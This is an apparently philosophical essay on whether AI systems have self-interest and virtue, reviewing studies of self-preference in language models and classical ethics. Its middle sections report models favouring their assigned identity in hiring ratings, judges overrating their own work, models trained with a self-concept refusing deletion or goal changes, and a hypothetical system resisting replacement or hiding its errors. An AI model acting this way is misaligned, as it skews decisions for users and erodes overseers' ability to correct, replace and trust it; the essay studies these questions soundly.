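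The claim that AI systems have no interests is also ambiguous. It may mean that nothing can go well or badly for them, which is true of a stone but not of a dog. Or it may mean that they don't act to protect anything of their own. A company has interests in this looser sense, because its lawyers will fight a hostile takeover even though the company feels nothing.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) lists several reasons to expect language models to be free of what it calls self-love. Humans probably evolved it because it helped them survive, and models haven't been through that kind of selection. Models also have no childhood in which to form an identity and no social life in which to compare themselves with others. If anything, their training in politeness might lead them to praise their rivals. Lehr and his co-authors, and presumably most people,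 would be surprised to find this bias in a machine.

### Parfit and the Buddhist teaching of no-self

Some philosophers have hoped that people could become less selfish by changing their minds about what a self is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought that once we know how the replica's body and mind are related to yours, there is nothing more to find out about whether the replica is you. What matters, in his view, is that someone will continue your memories, intentions and character, and this can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

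If Parfit was right, a person's connection to who they will be in forty years is a matter of degree. Their special concern for their own pension then looks less like a demand of reason and more like the concern they have for people close to them. Parfit reported that accepting this view made him care less about his own future and death, and more about other people.

The Buddhist teaching of no-self (*anattā*) similarly holds that a person is a changing stream of physical and mental events, with no lasting owner behind them. The eighth-century philosopher Śāntideva concluded that if pain has no owner, the fact that a pain is "mine" can't be a reason to prevent it before yours.

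If nobody's pain has an owner, it may follow that all pain matters equally, but it may also follow that all pain matters little. Denying the self gives someone who already cares about suffering a reason to care about it more widely, but it doesn't make anyone care in the first place. For much the same reason, Rousseau required his legislator to have goodwill as well as freedom from passion.

Some evidence also suggests that the belief doesn't have the expected effect on people. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, compared Tibetan monastics with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied the continuity of the self most firmly, so the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, they feared death more than any other group and were less willing to give up some of their own remaining life to extend somebody else's.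 A Buddhist could reply that agreeing with a doctrine is different from absorbing it through years of meditation.

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building four principles into AI systems. Mindfulness is monitoring one's own inner processes, emptiness is treating one's goals and beliefs as provisional, non-duality is loosening the boundary between self and other, and boundless care is impartial concern for the flourishing of all beings. Laukkonen and colleagues seem to recognise that the first three principles don't guarantee care, since they list it separately. When they prompted GPT-4o to reflect on the principles, it scored better on AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests. The result is weak evidence about whether the prompts made the model less selfish,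 because the benchmark measures the safety of its answers to users.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence would have to be indifferent to whether it continues to exist. The paper compares this to the Buddhist release from self-attachment, which some scholars consider compatible with pursuing goals and flourishing. It also acknowledges that a model may have been trained to say calmly that it doesn't mind being switched off while still having a suppressed preference to continue, and that the model's output alone can't show whether this is the case.

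*AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022) calls for richer models of AI agents with a sense of self, which it connects with responsible behaviour. An agent that didn't regard yesterday's promise as its own would have little reason to keep it today. So a sense of self may make an agent more responsible even if it puts fairness at risk. It would help to know how much bias a sense of self causes.

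### A model that is told it is somebody else

Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments on eight widely used models, with about 41,000 queries. In most of them, they gave a model a list of words, such as "joy", "peace", "war" and "failure", and asked it to write one of two names, say GPT or Gemini, after each. An unbiased model would give both names about the same share of the good words.

On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves. They paired their own name with good words and the rival's with bad words between 87 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. In one typical answer, GPT-4o paired its own name with "love", "smart" and "success", and Gemini's with "agony", "dumb" and "war".

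The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface programmers use, and the preference vanished. The figures were 51 per cent against Claude and 53 per cent against Gemini, neither distinguishable from chance. The likely explanation was the system prompt, hidden text that on the website begins by telling the model it is ChatGPT. Without this text, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

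This accident allowed an experiment that nobody could do on people. The researchers added one line, sometimes false, telling the model who it was.

| Model and rival | Told the truth | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |

The percentages show how often each model favoured its *real* name. When GPT-4o was told it was Gemini, it gave Gemini nearly all the good words. The preference reversed in three of the four pairings and fell to about chance in the other. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models also favoured themselves when told their real identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed the preference. GPT-4o and Gemini even came to favour Kingo, an AI system the researchers made up.

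GPT-4o also favoured the maker of whichever model it was told it was. It preferred OpenAI to Google 98 per cent of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10 per cent of the time when told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, but it chose Altman 38 per cent of the time under its own name and 9 per cent of the time when told it was Gemini.

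### Hiring and buying decisions

Sorting words into lists harms nobody, so Lehr and colleagues also posed as people with decisions to make. One was an executive hiring a marketing manager. The candidate praised GPT and dismissed Gemini in one version of the profile, and did the reverse in another. The other decisions concerned security software and a medical chatbot for a hospital, each built on one model or its competitor. The models rated the candidates and products on seven-point scales.

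When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave an average score of 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the candidate who praised Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. Overall, the models' answers favoured the option aligned with their assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased, tried in half of the set-ups, reduced this only to 64.9 per cent.

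The 65.6 per cent is an estimate of how often the self-aligned option would come out ahead, which the researchers calculated from the spread of the ratings. The models rated the options in separate conversations and never chose between them. The gaps in the ratings were often less than a quarter of a point, and they look large statistically because the models gave nearly the same rating every time. Such a gap would rarely make a good candidate lose to a poor one, but it could decide between two who were about equally good, and it would do so in the same direction in every company that used the model.

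The bias wasn't universal either. When Gemini was correctly told it was Gemini, it rated the hospital chatbot higher for safety when the chatbot ran on Claude. But in all twelve set-ups, a model's ratings were more favourable to itself when it was given its own name than when it was given a rival's.

The models may only have been playing a part, taking "You are ChatGPT" as a cue to talk as a loyal representative of ChatGPT would. Lehr and his co-authors reject this explanation, partly because the bias survived the instruction to be neutral. That doesn't seem decisive, since a loyal employee who is told to be neutral will often stay loyal, and a model playing one could do the same. Their stronger evidence comes from a version with no assigned identity, in which GPT-4o and Gemini still gave more good words to "me" and "myself" than to "not me" and "them". But the models learned from the writing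 of people who mostly think well of themselves, and may just have learned that "me" tends to appear with pleasant words.

Whichever explanation is right, the model marked the job candidate down for disliking the product it had been told it was. The model has no known interests, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that only a being with interests of its own will favour itself.

They don't show that models are more biased in this way than people, because no human subjects took part. A fair human version would be hard to design, since a single sentence can't convince a manager at Ford that she has always worked at Toyota.

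### Whether models overrate their own work

Other researchers have looked for self-preference in a more practical setting. Developers often ask language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Several studies found that a model tends to choose its own answer, even when that answer is worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model can vote for its own bad answer without being vain. A model usually writes a bad answer because the question is hard for it, which also makes it hard for the model to tell good answers from bad ones. If it guesses, it will vote for its own bad answer about half the time.

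To test this, they replaced the model's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On a set of everyday requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of 37.6 per cent of its vote to its own inferior answers and about 32.7 per cent to those from other models. Only the difference of 4.9 percentage points is evidence that the model favours itself.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and his colleagues attribute an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. In 44 per cent of their experiments, the model was either unbiased toward its own answers or biased against them. But the remaining self-preference was substantial for some models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

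Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality instead. Two separate models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it settled on a particular answer when neither was its own:

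self-preference = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a given answer by another model)

LongCat-Flash-Chat showed the strongest preference for its own work, at 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own work, at 19.3 − 42.2 = −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own work, nine disfavoured it and three were near zero.

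Claude might have a negative score because GPT-5 and Gemini overrated its answers and it judged them more accurately, rather than because it was modest. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily show fairness. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all models tend to favour their own work.

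Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when models applied criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. Eight of 12 models were significantly more likely to wrongly pass their own failed code than that of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, partly because it seldom made this mistake about other models' code. Overall, 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. Models were often lenient toward others from their own family as well.

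Pombal and his colleagues say that the bias persists when they control for how hard the tasks are. But some of it may come from blind spots. A programmer who misreads the instructions will write the wrong program, then miss the mistake when she checks it because she is still misreading them. This biases her judgement of her own work without any vanity on her part.

### Why these experiments don't contradict one another

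The experiments measured different things, so the 89.6 per cent does not show that nine-tenths of what Lehr and his co-authors found was also an illusion.

| | What the model saw | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and colleagues | Named models or products, and usually a line saying which model it was | The same judgement under different assigned identities | Favoured the assigned identity |
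| Roytburg and colleagues | Two unsigned answers | Votes for its own bad answers and for other models' bad answers | Uncertainty explained most of the apparent bias |
| Yang and colleagues | Two unsigned answers of similar quality | Choices involving its own answer and choices between others | 8 for themselves, 9 against, 3 near zero |
| Pombal and colleagues | An unsigned answer and a pass-or-fail criterion | Failures it wrongly passed, by author | Many models lenient to themselves |

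In the evaluator studies, nobody told the model which answer was its own, so it could favour itself only by recognising its own style or preferring the kind of answer it tends to write. The identity experiments gave the model a name but none of its own writing. Just as a novelist might mark her own chapters no higher than others in an anonymous competition, yet tell every interviewer that her publisher is the best, a model could show one bias without the other.

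Uncertainty about hard questions can't explain the hiring result, because the candidate's qualifications didn't change when the model's assigned identity did. But the hiring result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would overrate an unsigned essay it had written. The evidence that models favor their own name is strong and fairly consistent, at least in the models tested, while the evidence that they overrate their own work is mixed and varies greatly with the model and the task.

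### What a model takes "I" to mean

A model can favour whichever system it has been told it is, but that alone isn't a reason to think it has anything to protect. To find out whether it does, we would have to know what would count as its survival. A person has one body and one life, but the same model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and its developer can copy it, retrain it or replace it with a successor.

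*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) raises this problem about chatbots that talk as if they wanted to survive. According to the paper, such a chatbot is playing a character, or a range of possible characters. Each character would have its own idea of what it is, drawn from the conversation and the training data, and what it tries to save would depend on that idea.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by giving models different ideas of what they are. They took five open-weight models and trained separate copies of each on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, the goal being pursued or the model's preferences. The dialogues also defined what would count as the end of this self, for example that the model ends when its weights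 no longer exist anywhere. The researchers removed any statement that ending was bad, or that the model wanted or would do anything.

The trained models then had to accept or refuse a maintainer's proposals, such as deleting their weights or changing their goal. Every version became more likely to refuse the change that would end what it had learned to call "I". In models that identified with their weights, the refusal rate for deleting the weights rose by 45 percentage points. The models didn't become more protective in general. Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the change threatened something the model didn't identify with.

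Hao and Ho next asked about copies. The figures are averages over the five models.

| What "I" referred to | Said an identical copy was itself | Accepted replacement by that copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model | Approved making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
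| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The models that identified with something copyable were much more willing to let a copy replace them than those that identified with their running process, which usually refused because no copy could continue that process.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models without this special training. Their bias against being replaced fell by 8.7 to 16.5 percentage points when the successor was described as a fine-tuned version of themselves, and rose by 5 points when it was described as a competitor. Some bias remained even when the instructions told the models to accept replacement.

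The model that identifies with its weights follows Parfit closely. It lets the maintainer shut it down and delete it here because an exact copy exists elsewhere, which is roughly how Parfit thought we should regard the journey to Mars. But it doesn't show the wider concern for others that he hoped for. The models with copyable selves were more willing to approve extra copies of themselves that served no useful purpose. When they could configure a more capable successor, the models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of answers. The untrained models did so in 4 per cent, and nearly always had the successor follow the human operator.

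So a looser idea of the self made these models less attached to one instance of themselves, but it also gave them more to protect. All five versions gave "I" something to refer to, so this result doesn't refute the Buddhist view. A fairer test would use a model trained to regard "I" as a convenient word that refers to nothing lasting.

Nothing in the added training presented ending as bad, so it is also puzzling that the models resisted at all. Hao and Ho attribute the pattern to the logic of each self-conception. That logic can explain *which* thing a model protects, but a definition of death doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to avoid dying. The reason may have come from the models' original training on human writing, in which most people want to go on living. This would fit the finding that models associate "me" with good things before they are told who "me" is, although neither experiment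 tested the connection.

These results come from hypothetical multiple-choice questions, a small set of training dialogues and a single training run for each version. No model could copy itself or stop anyone from deleting it. Hao and Ho have shown that training which mentions no wants can make a model act, at least in hypothetical questions, as though it had something to lose. They take no position on whether any of the models has experiences, so they haven't shown that deletion can harm a model.

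### Why almost any goal gives a reason to persist

A system could have a reason to preserve itself even if it had no idea of a self and no human attitudes toward death. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it can't win while it is off.

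Suppose an AI system schedules vaccine deliveries and its only goal is to get as many doses as possible to clinics. It expects to deliver 1,000 doses a day and its replacement to deliver 900. By its own estimate, being replaced for a year would mean 36,500 fewer doses. If it can foresee being replaced and do something about it, its goal gives it a reason to interfere, even if it doesn't fear death or value itself at all.

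By the same calculation, if the replacement would deliver 1,100 doses, the goal gives the system a reason to help with its own removal. Consistent with this, the models that identified with their goal were the most willing of the five trained versions to be replaced, both by an identical copy and by an unrelated model. A goal that can be finished also gives no reason to continue afterwards, and designers may be able to build in a willingness to be corrected. Omohundro's point is therefore about what a goal tends to give a system reason to do, and the strength of that tendency depends on the goal and on what the system expects to happen if it is removed.

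Instrumental self-preservation of this kind isn't self-interest. A surgeon who refuses to give up her place in a lifeboat because there are injured people on shore may be thinking only of them, but she isn't an impartial judge of who should have the place. Similarly, the vaccine system would be a poor choice to investigate complaints about its own errors, since an honest report might get it replaced.

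The vaccine system would be unreliable in a different way from Murdoch's mother-in-law, whose jealousy distorted what she saw although she behaved faultlessly. The system must recognise its errors to deliver more doses, so it has a reason to hide them but not to misjudge them. For someone who relies on its reports, that could be worse than a sincere mistake.

### Generosity with somebody else's money

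If models have little self-interest, one might expect them to be generous. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models 17 two-option dilemmas, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The models chose the option that helped others 65.6 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 48 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

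The models also rated their own altruism on a questionnaire, and their average score converts to 77.5 per cent. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, 18 of the 24 by more than 5 percentage points. If so, models share this tendency with people.

But the two figures aren't on the same scale. Someone who gives herself 6 out of 7 for caring about others gets a converted score of 83 per cent, but she hasn't predicted that she will choose the generous option in 83 per cent of dilemmas. Some dilemmas were also meant to be hard. One asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a sensible, generous person might wait.

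The study has a more basic limitation for our purposes, which Andric acknowledges. To stop the models from hedging, he asked them to advise a friend, so when a model recommended giving away $100, the money was the friend's. We can learn from this how models give advice, but a person who is generous with a friend's money may be very careful with her own. A model has no free time to give up, so it is hard to see how the experiment could be repeated with the model's own interests at stake. The nearest equivalent would be to have it choose between benefiting users and something like its own continued operation.

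### Which premise fails

The strong premise, that only a being with interests of its own will favour itself, fails most clearly. GPT-4o favoured ChatGPT, Gemini or a product that didn't exist, depending on one line of text. It can't have been pursuing its own good in all these cases. This doesn't refute the weaker premise, that only a being with interests can be corrupted by *self-interest*. But even if that premise is true, a model can still recommend its maker's products.

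None of these experiments shows that anything is good or bad for a language model, so in that sense the claim that AI systems have no interests still stands. The claim is doubtful if having interests means acting to protect something of one's own. A small amount of training about identity produced the beginnings of such behavior in a model's answers, and Omohundro's argument suggests that a capable system with long-term goals may develop it without such training.

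A narrower version of the original argument is still useful. Many of the ordinary ways of corrupting a judge don't work on a language model, because it has no mortgage, career ambitions or family grudges. The bias it does show depends heavily on information that we can often withhold. Suppose a mediator in a dispute between two software companies wants to consult a model that one of them made. The mediator can run the model without a prompt that names it, and call the companies A and B. This won't remove every bias, because the facts may reveal which company is which, and a model can sometimes recognise its own writing. But we expect a human mediator who owns shares in company A to step aside, because no procedure could make her forget that she owns them.

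## Whether freedom from temptation is a virtue

A mediator who owns shares in one of the companies before her must resist the temptation to favor it, which a language model in her place wouldn't have. That may make the model safer to rely on. It is less clear that lacking the temptation makes the model good in the way a person can be, because we often praise people for being fair when they could easily have been unfair.

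We can isolate the question by imagining a machine that never feels greed, fear or envy and always acts fairly. Current AI systems fall well short, since they flatter their users and favour the name in their instructions. Suppose a town needs someone to divide a relief fund among forty families after a flood. Amy and Bea could both do it, and each has a sister among the claimants. Amy badly wants to give her sister extra, but she stops herself. Bea would once have felt the same, but over the years she has lost the wish to use public money this way. The machine has no sister and has never wanted to favour anyone.

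All three would divide the fund in the same fair way, so the families have no reason to prefer one to another. We want to know whether the machine is more virtuous than Amy and Bea, or only less likely to act unfairly next time.

### Aristotle on temperate people and gods

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks the temperate person above the self-controlled one. Neither overindulges in food, drink or sex, but the self-controlled person resists bad appetites that the temperate person doesn't have. If we extend this from bodily pleasures to fairness, Bea is better than Amy, because Bea's desires agree with her judgement, while part of Amy wants something she knows is wrong.

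Like Bea, the machine has no bad appetites, but that may not make it as good as she is. Aristotle considers a similar case in book X, chapter 8, where he asks what virtuous acts the gods could perform. He finds it ridiculous to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face and nobody to give money to. He also thinks it would be tasteless to praise them for temperance, because they have no bad appetites.

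In book VII of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that a god, like an animal, has no virtue. He doesn't mean this as a criticism of the gods, because he considers their condition higher than virtue. On this view, a being can rank above the most virtuous person without being virtuous.

A machine that lacks bad appetites doesn't necessarily rank as high as the gods, since a stone lacks them too. For Aristotle, the gods are superior because they have perfect happiness and a life of contemplation. We would need to know what the machine has to decide whether it is more like a god or a stone.

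Bea differs from both because she has appetites and attachments. Aristotle's temperate person enjoys the right pleasures to the right extent, and he thinks that someone who enjoyed nothing would hardly be human. Bea loves her sister and will put her up for a month. Part of being fair, for Bea, is knowing that it is right to favor her sister at home but not when handling the relief fund's money, a distinction the machine never has to learn.

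### When a temptation is a good sign

In *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, Long rejects both the idea, found in many popular sayings, that bravery means being afraid and acting anyway, and the opposite idea that a virtuous person feels no temptation at all.

He argues against the idea that virtue requires struggle by imagining that he has a constant, powerful urge to torture the people he meets, which he always resists. If struggling made people virtuous, he would be among the most virtuous people alive, but anyone who learned about the urge would be horrified.

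Long argues that a virtuous person can feel fear or reluctance about doing the right thing. He draws on Aristotle's view that brave people feel fear even of dangers they are right to face. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger should be afraid of the flames, because burns are bad, even though the rescue matters more. In an example Long takes from the philosopher Karen Stohr, an officer who has to tell families that a soldier has died ought to feel some reluctance, and we would think badly of one who looked forward to it.

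According to Long, the difference is whether the person gives up anything worth having. A rescuer gives up her safety, but someone who refrains from torture gives up nothing of value. If Long is right, it can be a fault to be dispassionate, as Firth required his ideal observer to be.

On this view, the machine's lack of envy is no loss, but its lack of fear or reluctance might be. Refusing Amy's sister extra money is right, but it means the sister will spend the winter in a caravan. Someone who felt nothing about that might be overlooking a real hardship.

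The machine could take the cost into account without feeling it, for instance by looking for a cheaper way to house her. This answers one of Long's reasons for valuing fear, that people who don't respond to the badness of burns won't choose reliably in a fire. It doesn't fully answer the example of the officer. An officer who delivered the news perfectly but felt nothing would still seem to lack something, because we want her to care about the family, not only treat them well.

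### Kant's holy will

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a *holy will*, such as God's, which necessarily wills what reason requires. He thinks the word "ought" doesn't apply to such a will because it would never do otherwise. The word does apply to a person dividing a fund, who might divide it unfairly.

For Kant, virtue is the strength to do one's duty against obstacles, especially one's own inclinations. A holy being meets no such obstacles, so it has no virtue, although it is morally higher than we are. Aristotle reaches a similar conclusion.

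In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant calls it an illusion that human virtue outshines the holiness of a being who is never tempted. He argues that we can measure someone's strength only by the obstacles she overcomes, so we mistake the obstacles for the strength itself. A weightlifter is just as strong after she puts down the weights, though we can no longer see how strong she is.

Long similarly points out that Kant doesn't require us to act against our inclinations. Kant thinks only that it is easier to tell whether duty or inclination moved someone when the two conflict. Amy's struggle therefore gives us better evidence of her motive than Bea's ease does, but it doesn't make her the better person. The machine never struggles, so it never gives us this kind of evidence.

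Even a machine that couldn't act unfairly might not have a holy will, because a holy will acts on reasons it understands. Kant scorned the idea that having inner causes is enough for freedom. He said that a clockwork turnspit, a device for roasting meat, would be free in that sense, since it keeps moving by itself once wound. A machine's perfect record doesn't show whether it follows its program as the turnspit follows its spring, or grasps why the division is fair and acts for that reason. In the first case it is neither holy nor virtuous in Kant's sense, and in the second it might be holy.

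### Foot's corrective thesis

The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978) that virtues are corrective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that, on her account, a virtue is a disposition of the will, is generally beneficial, and corrects some bad tendency that human beings commonly have. Courage corrects our fear, and temperance our appetites. Justice and charity instead make up for a lack of motivation, since most of us care less about other people's rights and welfare than about our own.

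This suggests an argument against virtuous machines:

1. Every virtue corrects a temptation or a lack of motivation.
2. The machine has no temptations and no lack of motivation.
3. Therefore the machine has no virtues.

As it stands, the argument would also show that Bea isn't just, since she no longer has the temptation either. Foot avoids this result because she is talking about tendencies that people have in general. A particular person needn't have them, so someone who has always found it easy to be generous can still have the virtue of charity. The first premise is plausible only if it is about general tendencies, and then the conclusion doesn't follow from facts about one machine, because we would have to know what machines in general are like.

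The second premise is false of machines in general, at least today. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, and several of them favoured doing nothing in the moral dilemmas described earlier. Foot thought that what counts as a virtue depends on human nature. If the same reasoning applies to machines, their virtues will differ from ours. Frankness would be an important virtue for them because it corrects flattery, but temperance about food and drink wouldn't be a virtue at all.

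If developers removed the tendency to flatter from every future model, frankness would no longer correct anything, so on this view it would stop being a virtue in machines. The machines would be no worse off for this, just as people who never fall ill are no worse off without medicine. So even if the argument's conclusion is true of our imaginary machine, it doesn't count against the machine.

The requirement that a virtue be a disposition of the will, which for Foot includes a person's innermost desires, is harder to meet. She gives the example of someone who means well but has never learned first aid. A person who really cared about others would have taken the trouble to learn it. Similarly, if Bea noticed that the flood relief forms were only in English, she would try to find the families who couldn't read them. A machine might divide the money perfectly among the forty applicants and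 never look for people who hadn't applied. If it looked for them without being asked, that would be better evidence of something like concern than another perfectly fair division.

Foot's later view is even harder to apply to machines. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she held that we judge a living thing by what is normal and necessary for its kind, as we judge an oak by its roots, and that human virtues are what people need to live well as human beings. A machine isn't a living thing and belongs to no such kind. It could be a good machine as a knife can be a good knife, but only in the sense that it serves our purposes well.

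### Whether difficulty adds to virtue

Foot also asked whether someone who finds it hard to act well has more virtue than someone who finds it easy. Her answer depends on where the difficulty comes from. A poor man who hands in a full wallet he has found shows more virtue because his poverty makes it harder to do. But if a well-off man is tempted to keep the wallet, the temptation shows that he isn't thoroughly honest.

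The same goes for Amy. If her sister is about to lose her home, almost anyone would be tempted to give her public money, and Amy deserves credit for resisting. If her sister just wants a bigger kitchen, it is a flaw in Amy to be strongly tempted.

Foot would not have concluded that Amy must be the more virtuous of the two in the harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that people who face such obstacles must *show* more virtue, but don't necessarily *have* more. Those who have it easier haven't faced the same test. The machine has had it easier than anyone, so its perfect record is little evidence of how it would do under pressure.

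Long gives two reasons why someone who isn't tempted now can still deserve credit. One is past effort. A hurdler who clears the bars easily has trained for years. Bea also worked to become who she is, as did the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, who learned to see her son's wife more justly. The machine was trained too, but its developers made the effort by choosing the examples and adjusting its weights, so we would more naturally praise them for the result.

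The other way is counterfactual. Long quotes a passage attributed to Aristotle in which the temperate person has no bad appetites but could master them if they arose. We can test whether a machine has this ability by tempting it. GPT-4o would have failed such a test, since it showed no preference between AI models until Lehr and his colleagues told it which one it was.

We could test the machine that divides the flood fund by having claimants plead with it for hours, offer it favours or threaten to have it replaced. If it still divided the money fairly, it would have passed a test that many people fail. If it felt no temptation, its fairness would be closer to Bea's ease than to Amy's self-control, but we would know that it didn't depend on the absence of pressure.

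### Virtue as a trait that reliably does good

On some accounts, virtue requires neither good motives nor struggle. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), the philosopher Julia Driver defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Suppose that Amy would give in to temptation in one fund out of 50 and Bea in one out of 500, while the machine never would. On Driver's definition, if the machine's fairness counts as a character trait and the three don't differ in any other way, the machine is the most virtuous and Amy the least.

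Most followers of Aristotle would object that this leaves out what makes a trait a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, whether someone is honest depends on her reasons as well as her conduct, because she might avoid cheating only out of fear of being caught.

Motives matter partly because they help us predict when someone will stop behaving well. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business may cheat a tourist who will never come back. An AI system without greed won't fail for that reason, but it may still fail in a case unlike those in its training, and we can't predict this from its record alone.

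Driver's account also makes virtue depend on one's surroundings. Suppose the machine always accepts official-looking documents as genuine. In an honest town this helps it pay families quickly, but in a town full of forgers it would mostly benefit the forgers. The trait would therefore be a virtue only in the first town, even though the machine is the same in both. Critics think this shows that the definition is wrong. Either way, a council considering buying the machine should check what conditions it was working in when it built up its record.

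### Robots as moral saints

In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1995), the computer scientist James Gips observed that few people live as moral saints and suggested that a robot could. Much of what stops people from doing what they believe is right, such as laziness or self-interest, need not exist in a robot.

Susan Wolf had already questioned whether sainthood is worth wanting. *Moral Saints* (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and Wolf said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read novels or learn the oboe. He will also have trouble enjoying a cynical joke, since he has to look for the best in people. One kind of saint, the Loving Saint, is happy because others are happy, and seems unable to see what is good in anything else. The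 other, the Rational Saint, has ordinary interests but gives them up out of duty, which makes one wonder whether he hates himself.

A defender of Gips can reply that most of this doesn't apply to robots. A robot that works all night for famine relief isn't giving up the oboe to do it, and it has no life that its goodness could impoverish. But for the same reason, it isn't quite either of Wolf's saints. It can't find its own happiness in other people's and has no interests to sacrifice, so it fits her definition only in its actions.

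Her worry applies again if we treat the robot as a model for ourselves. Someone who asked it every evening what a saint would do might well give up their friends, as in Hooker's example of raising money for the poor. The robot can be admirable at its work without being an ideal for people, who have lives outside their work.

Gips's suggestion also requires somebody to tell the robot what is morally good. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) considers an AI whose designers tell it to satisfy people's preferences except those that cause others severe distress. It might free convicted criminals and stop parents from sending a badly behaved child to her room. Such an AI would never be tempted to depart from its principles, so a mistake in them would affect everything it did. A person with bad principles sometimes acts better than her principles require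 because she feels sorry for someone.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he didn't expect them to be perfect. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car because he can't wait to find out who is inside. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend.

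Arkin cites a 2006 survey by Army medical researchers of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property when they didn't need to. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers and Marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

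The survey is good evidence that human soldiers could behave much better, and the true rate of abuse may be higher, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct. But the survey didn't include robots, so we can't use it to compare them with soldiers. The link between anger and abuse is also only a correlation. Angry soldiers may have seen heavier fighting or lost more friends, so we can't infer that removing their anger would have halved the abuse.

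Removing some human failings may also make others worse. Arvan argues that this is a serious risk with machines that understand morality somewhat as we do but lack some of our sources of error. For instance, fear makes soldiers shoot too early, but it also makes them cautious about entering a crowded market. A machine with a soldier's overconfidence but no fear might kill more civilians.

Strong feelings have also saved civilians. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the US helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He probably would not have done this if he hadn't been horrified by what he saw. Arkin could answer that robots with the right constraints would never have begun the massacre. That seems right as long as the constraints stay in place, but a commander who wanted a massacre might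 be able to remove them from every robot at once, whereas he would have to persuade or frighten human soldiers one by one.

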